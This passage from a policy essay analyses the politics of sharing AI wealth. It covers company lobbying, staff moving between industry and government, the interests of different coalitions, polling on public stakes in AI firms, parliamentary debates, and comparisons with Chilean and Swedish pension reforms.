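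The other companies also disagreed with one another. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's main AI safety law, in September 2025, before it passed. A month earlier, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which Nvidia opposes because it sells them. Chile's pension companies all sold the same service under the same law, and their association could represent them for most of their history. No single association could represent AI developers, chip makers and investors.

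### Moves between companies and government

Trump brought several people from the industry into his administration in 2025. Sacks, a venture capitalist, kept stakes in many technology companies under ethics waivers while he advised the president on AI. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz, the firm run by Leading the Future's two largest donors, to work on AI policy at the White House. Scott Kupor, another partner at the firm, became head of the federal government's personnel office. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been an executive at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

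AI companies have in turn hired people from government. OpenAI's vice president of global policy had been Newsom's chief of staff, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams, a left-wing news site. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had also hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as secretary of the army. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House, and in February 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board.

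Of these moves, Sacks's appointment has the strongest link to a decision, because he promoted the December 2025 order against state laws. But Trump knew his opinions when he chose him and might have wanted the order anyway, so the appointment may show that the two men already agreed rather than that an investor changed the president's mind. Former officials have not been able to protect Anthropic from the administration either. Early in 2026 the Pentagon cut ties with the company after a dispute over military uses of its models.

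None of these appointments concerned public funds or citizens' accounts. They would matter more if the government took a stake in AI companies, because officials who had worked for those companies, or hoped to, might help set the terms.

### Are the companies' own plans early concessions?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for sharing the gains from AI before any law required them to share anything. Companies sometimes offer a small concession to avoid a larger one, as Swedish employers did with voluntary profit-sharing in 1976.

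Sanders's levy would cost OpenAI ten times as much as the 5 per cent stake the company has discussed with the Trump administration. A gift of shares can also weaken support for a law. If tens of millions of families held AI shares in their children's accounts, a politician proposing a levy would have to explain to those families why their shares might fall. More generally, Common Dreams accuses OpenAI of spending and lobbying to push a "self-interested AI narrative" at the expense of a wider debate.

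In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain regulations that would hurt its competitors. Citation Needed also reports that critics think the policies Anthropic supports would help its business. Testing and auditing rules can have this effect because a small developer may have to spend a larger share of its income on compliance. But Lehane wants national safety rules to cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories with the most capable models, and exempting small developers would remove much of that advantage.

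The companies answer that they support rules that restrict them. Anthropic says governments should be able to fine developers, verify their safety claims and, in the end, block a dangerous model, including one of Anthropic's. It has also been open to token taxes, which would reduce its revenue. OpenAI says people should judge its views by its public statements and actions.

OpenAI's record on sharing gains supports both readings. Altman proposed his yearly levy on large companies in 2021, when no legislator was threatening to take any of OpenAI's shares, so he cannot have been trying to avoid a harsher measure. But OpenAI's April 2026 paper, published when a levy had become more realistic, left out his proposal.

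Both companies have gone further on safety than on sharing gains. They have endorsed specific safety bills that would bind them, some over the objections of others in the industry, but neither company's plan for sharing gains commits it to a rate, a date or a fund manager. This may be because sharing gains is a newer subject with few detailed bills to endorse. It may also be because safety rules cost a large developer much less than giving up a tenth of its shares would.

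A company could help show that its support for a public fund is a real commitment, and not an attempt to avoid something worse, by backing a law with a fixed rate and continuing to back it if a weaker bill appeared. It could also make its offer without asking for anything in return, such as permission to release a model or protection from later taxes. Federal lobbying reports must name the bills that a company's lobbyists work on, so anyone can check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are paying people to support a public fund, oppose one, or do neither.

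A concession made for selfish reasons can still be worth having. The tax-funded pension that Chile introduced in 2008 suited the pension companies, but it also raised the incomes of poor old people.

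## Which coalitions could form over AI gains

Chile's pension companies could accept the public pension introduced in 2008 because taxpayers paid for it. Coalitions over AI gains will also depend on who pays. A rough prediction requires estimating, for each group, what each member gains or loses, how many people share that stake, how easily they can organise, and what change to the plan would win their support. By Olson's reasoning, small groups with a lot at stake usually lobby hardest.

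Most plans would give the government a compulsory stake in AI companies (as Senator Sanders proposes), put company shares in private accounts, or tax capital and pay out the money in cash. Sanders's office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out $350 billion a year. The same shares, divided equally, would put about $20,400 in an account for every American. If American capital earned $8 trillion a year (a round number for illustration), an extra 4.4 per cent tax on that income would raise about the same $350 billion.

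### What each group stands to gain or lose

Owners of AI companies would lose half of their shares to the compulsory stake. The general tax would cost them far less, because all owners of capital, including landlords and banks, would pay it. Private accounts might cost them nothing, and if the government bought the shares on the market, the share price would rise. These owners are few and already have their own election committees. They might support a small stake that came with a promise of no further levies. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, from a newsletter for large investors, suggests that a government stake could make OpenAI harder to attack and "harder to tax punitively".

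Other industries have the opposite interest in principle, since they would pay a general tax but not a levy on AI companies. They would still be doubtful allies for Sanders. Swedish employers of all kinds fought the wage-earner funds, and a car maker could reasonably expect a levy on its own industry to follow.

Fund managers have the most to gain from private accounts. At the Trump Accounts' maximum fee of 0.1 per cent, $7 trillion of shares would earn them $7 billion a year, compared with at most $9 million now. A public fund that managed its own money would pay them nothing and would take some of the AI shares they already hold for customers. They have stayed out of the debate so far, probably because the existing accounts are too small to matter. They would have a much stronger reason to lobby once a law determined the default manager for hundreds of millions of people.

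Whether ordinary savers gain or lose depends on how many AI shares they own and how long they expect to live. If the Sanders fund pays $1,020 a year and future payments are discounted at 5 per cent a year, fifteen years of payments are worth about $10,600 today, and fifty years about $18,600. The levy would take $10,600 from someone with $21,200 of AI shares, which is the amount in an S&P 500 fund worth about $53,000 if AI companies make up 40 per cent of it. So somebody with fifteen years to live would lose if they had more than about $53,000 in such a fund, while somebody with fifty years to live could have up to about $93,000 and still gain.

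Few people in their twenties own that much, and many retired people with workplace accounts own more. Older Americans are also better organised, and their lobby, AARP, helped to defeat President Bush's pension accounts in 2005. But the losers would be a minority. According to Gardels's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of shares. If American shareholders bore the whole levy in that proportion, the other nine tenths would lose about $1,600 each on average and receive $1,020 every year.

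Young people without assets gain from every design, but they are scattered and hard to organise. Cash now would be most useful to them, and the accounts would not provide it unless the law allowed early withdrawals.

Treasuries tend to prefer money they control. A finance minister can redirect tax revenue later, as Alaska's legislators did with the oil dividend. A public stake gives the state free shares, but the treasury benefits only if parliament spends the income on services instead of cheques. Private accounts cost the treasury almost nothing if companies supply the shares, but putting $1,000 of public money into an account for every American would cost $343 billion.

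Most AI plans would add to union members' pensions instead of replacing them, so unions are unlikely to oppose them outright. But a payment to every citizen gives nobody a reason to join a union. Union leaders would care more about the labour seat on Sanders's commission and a say over how employers use AI.

Countries without leading AI firms would get nothing from an American fund, and their savers could lose money because of it. Norway's oil fund owns 1.5 per cent of listed companies worldwide. If it owned the same share of the companies that Sanders wants to tax, the levy would cost it about $100 billion.

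| Group | Compulsory public stake | Accounts filled with shares | Cash from capital taxes | What might win support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI firms | Strongly against | For, if others pay or the gift is small | Against | A small stake with no later levy |
| Fund managers | Against | Strongly for | Mildly against | Contracts to run the accounts |
| Unions | For | Divided | For | Board seats; a say over AI at work |
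| Treasuries | Divided | For, if companies supply the shares | For | Control over the spending |
| Older savers with many shares | Against | Indifferent | Against | An exemption for retirement savings |
| Young people without assets | For | For | Strongly for | Money they can use now |
| Countries without leading AI firms | Against | Against, if a levy supplies the shares | Divided | A right to tax AI sales |

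A coalition for accounts would be the easiest to build, because AI firms and fund managers could both support them. Both would do so only if the companies' contribution stayed too small to give people much. The compulsory stake offers most people more, but its likely supporters are harder to organise than its opponents.

### What voters say about public stakes

In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked American adults about a proposal to make AI companies hand over half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. The proposal was favoured by 69 per cent of the 849 people who read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and by 64 per cent of another 841 people whose question named Sanders. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of five points.

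In the version without the name, support was 81 per cent among people under 30 and 62 per cent among those aged 65 or over. The estimates predict more support among younger people, but most older people were in favour too. That may be because the question left out anything that would worry a saver. It did not mention retirement accounts, or the objections that The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists, such as property rights and lower investment. It also had no "not sure" option, so people who had never thought about the subject had to choose a side.

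Sanders's name mattered more to Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of them supported the proposal when it came from an anonymous senator and 48 per cent when it carried Sanders's name. Among Democrats, 82 per cent supported the anonymous version.

Other poll questions find less support. In July, almost half of Americans in another poll called it a bad idea for the government to take part-ownership of American companies, according to International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026). Napolitan News Service (2025) surveyed 1,000 registered voters in August 2025 and found that 56 per cent disapproved of government ownership. Yet the same voters favoured the government's stake in Intel by 43 to 38 per cent, and wanted the government to sell the shares as quickly as possible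 by 43 to 32 per cent. People seem to view a particular deal more favourably than the principle, and a fund that keeps its shares permanently may win less support than a one-off purchase.

The best test of how opinions hold up after people hear both sides comes from CSAIP, a group that campaigns for broad sharing of AI gains. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey of 79 economic policies in which respondents read a short argument for and against each policy before choosing. Afterward, 61 of the 79 still had more supporters than opponents. Training and other job-market measures did clearly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. CSAIP has an interest in the results, but this last finding does not favor the bold redistribution it wants legislators to keep considering.

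Cash does better when people can choose several policies. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate June survey of 1,000 adults, who could choose any of seven policies. Taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend came first with 39.9 per cent, but its lead over free retraining (37.3 per cent) and easier unemployment benefits (36.3 per cent) was within the margin of error. If cash were as attractive as the estimates suggest, it should have had a clearer lead.

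The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the best evidence from outside the United States, a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Given two futures in which AI does most tasks, 52 per cent preferred guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent a guaranteed income. For their own communities, 57 per cent wanted free public services and only 10 per cent wanted cash. But 67 per cent wanted a global AI fund to send cash directly to people. Corruption was the most common worry about such a fund, and 56 per cent distrusted their own government, which probably explains the switch to cash. The respondents were internet users, and two thirds were under 35, so they do not represent their countries.

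### What legislators talk about

Voters may like a plan that no party is promoting. The political scientists Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, looked for party positions in 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 speeches that used words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model, which was not shown the speaker's party, then recorded whether each speech described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted to do. On a sample of 538 speeches, it agreed with a human coder 97.8 per cent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work.

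Of the responses that legislators proposed, 55.2 per cent were about enabling AI and investing in it, 21.8 per cent were about regulation and restriction, and 20.6 per cent were about training. Compensation made up 2.3 per cent, or about 125 mentions in more than three years, even though the category included income support, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income.

| Party family | How its speakers described AI's effect on work | Main response |
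|---|---|---|
| Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic | Mostly an opportunity | Enable and invest |
| Radical right | Mostly an opportunity | Enable and invest |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enable and invest, by a smaller margin |
| Green | More often a threat | Evenly split between enabling and regulating |
| Radical left | A threat, in about nine of ten speeches that took a view | Regulate and restrict |

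Radical-right legislators, surprisingly, talked about competitiveness, as the mainstream right did. Earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for radical-right parties, so promising to protect or compensate them might have won votes. Governing parties were also more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties, after controlling for ideology, country and year, which fits a treasury's interest in growth.

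The low figure for compensation is weaker evidence about AI funds than it looks. Chueri and Törnberg counted taxes meant to discourage firms from replacing workers as regulation, so a speech for a robot tax might not appear under compensation. They also included only speeches that connected AI with work, and stopped collecting them two months before Sanders introduced his bill. Even so, a party that had made sharing AI gains a central cause would appear in these speeches. Compensation was rare in every party family, and most mentions of it came from the left. Chueri and Törnberg think too few people may have lost out to AI so far for parties to organise around them, and that visible job losses could change this.

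### What unions have asked for

Unions have published more about control over AI than about ownership of it. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, published AI principles covering bargaining rights, training, copyright, transparency and limits on harmful uses at work. The principles did not include a public fund or investment accounts. Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft law in 2024 that would give workers rights over automated decisions. In 2025 it asked for conditions on public money for AI research and for workers to share in the productivity gains. Both federations' demands are closer to the regulation column of the parliamentary study than to any of the three designs.

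Unions at companies that profit from AI can also bargain directly for part of the gains. In 2026, workers at Samsung Electronics suspended a planned 18-day strike after South Korean officials intervened (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). The deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, linked the dispute to the question of who should benefit from AI and said that the public must benefit too. A union that wins a good settlement at one chip maker has less need of a national fund, but the settlement does nothing for a cleaner at another company. Swedish unions faced this problem in the 1970s and proposed Meidner's funds to address it.

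### Where left and right agree

Sanders and Trump both want the public to own part of the AI industry. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that Trump liked the idea of giving Americans a stake, according to *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* (Tom's Hardware). Vance argued that extreme concentration of wealth during the industrial revolution led Europe to fascism and communism.

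Coalitions for sharing AI gains broadly have voters to appeal to. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a 2026 poll in which 52 per cent of voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country than big government, and 47 per cent said the reverse. In 2019, 58 per cent had called big government the greater threat. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* cites polling in which the most popular answer was that every citizen should own robots and AI equally. Trump voters were somewhat more likely than others to prefer private owners, but more of them favoured broad sharing than private ownership.

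The agreement breaks down over what people would receive. Vance rejected Sanders's yearly cash payments, saying that redistribution had "never provided a stable society". He preferred "pre-distribution", by which he means giving workers a stronger bargaining position. Gardels uses the same word for accounts that hold shares, and hopes they could unite populists such as Vance and Steve Bannon with younger Democrats. Under his plan, the largest technology companies would contribute shares worth 1 per cent of their value each year, and the government would pass them straight to personal accounts without owning them. Conservatives could accept that more easily than a federal commission with half the votes in every AI company, and the plan would also suit fund managers.

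Many on the left want the government to own the shares. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits. In a September poll of Democratic voters, far more supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it, according to People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026). But the officials in charge would currently answer to Trump, and a February survey found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Some Democrats may therefore prefer private accounts while Trump is in office, and some Republicans may prefer them afterwards.

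The two sides also disagree on whether companies should be forced to give up shares. OpenAI would donate its shares, whereas Sanders would require every large AI company to hand them over (Fortune, 2026). A donation could pass with the companies' support, but a levy would need legislators in both parties to vote against some of the largest donors in American politics. The agreement between Sanders and Trump has not produced a bill that both support.

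### Where the pension comparison misleads

Sharing AI gains should be easier in some ways than reforming pensions was. No dedicated fee industry depends on the current distribution of AI gains the way Chile's pension companies depend on compulsory contributions, so a legislature could set up a public fund now without taking business from existing fund managers. Governments would also avoid the transition cost that drove Argentina, Hungary and Poland to take over pension accounts, unless they diverted existing contributions to pay for the new plan. The Trump Accounts may end the first advantage, because each year of deposits gives their managers more business to defend.

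In other ways, a coalition over AI gains should be harder to form. Everyone could see that pension reform concerned a known share of each month's wages. AI gains may turn out enormous or disappointing, and they may go to chip makers or power companies instead of the firms politicians now want to tax. Workers have little reason to protest if they never receive a dividend on profits that may not arrive. Uncertainty might also help a deal, because owners who are unsure of future profits may give up a share of them for less. But Yelizarova argues in *The Missing Institution* that public stakes are difficult because governments would have to know where the value will end up and act before private investors have locked in their claims, and the opportunity may close quickly.

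The gains from AI are also global, whereas Chile's savers, pension companies and legislators all lived under one law. Yelizarova, a researcher at the Windfall Trust, proposes a worldwide fund that would begin by paying the poorest communities. She cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which $1.7 trillion would reach the Global South outside China. She expects resistance from industries and from governments reluctant to give up sovereignty. The coalition behind the fund would be weaker than any in the pension reforms, because the people who would gain most from it do not vote in the countries that would pay for it.

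AI companies can also act faster than pension companies did. Chile's AFPs spent decades building their influence, while Leading the Future had plenty of money from the start. Pension companies needed a national licence and could not take their customers abroad, whereas an AI company can change its legal structure, sign customers in another country or move some of its research while a legislature is still debating.

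Data centres are much less mobile, which gives other countries something to bargain with. The Labour MP Byrne (2026) reports in *A Piece of the Machine* that 315 more data-centre projects had applied for electricity connections in Britain by July 2026. Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help create them. A government can charge for a faster grid connection without owning an AI laboratory, though an AI company may build somewhere cheaper if the price is too high. Byrne sees the fund partly as a way to win public consent for AI. He cites a May poll by King's College London in which 65 per cent of the British public expected the benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 per cent expected society to share them fairly.

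### Steering AI instead of sharing the proceeds

Some researchers think that all three designs intervene too late. Chueri and Törnberg argue that the same technology can replace workers, help them or monitor them, depending on the rules for its use. Politics can therefore affect who wins and loses before anybody needs compensation. In 2023, the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed two ways to do this. The first was to tax the employment of workers and the ownership of machines at similar rates, so that firms would not automate jobs merely to save tax. The second was to spend more public money on research into tools that help people do their work.

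Voters' preferences lend some support to this view. People in the 64-country survey preferred jobs to a guaranteed income, and many explained that work gave them purpose and company. A yearly cheque cannot replace those, or stop an employer from using software to watch its staff. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

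Steering may not be enough, because legislators may not know in advance which uses of AI will replace people, and firms may move the work to a country with looser rules. If AI could eventually do every essential task, the extreme case Growiec and colleagues describe, rules that kept people in jobs would become more expensive each year. Income would still shift to the owners of capital, and a country with no system for sharing it would have to create one when those owners were at their most powerful.

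Governments can both restrict AI and share its gains, but each policy affects support for the other. Sanders proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, three months before introducing a fund whose payments depend on the value of AI companies. If the fund came first, every American would have a financial reason to oppose the moratorium. Alaskans have had a similar interest in oil since 1982, when the state began paying them dividends from a fund built on oil revenue.
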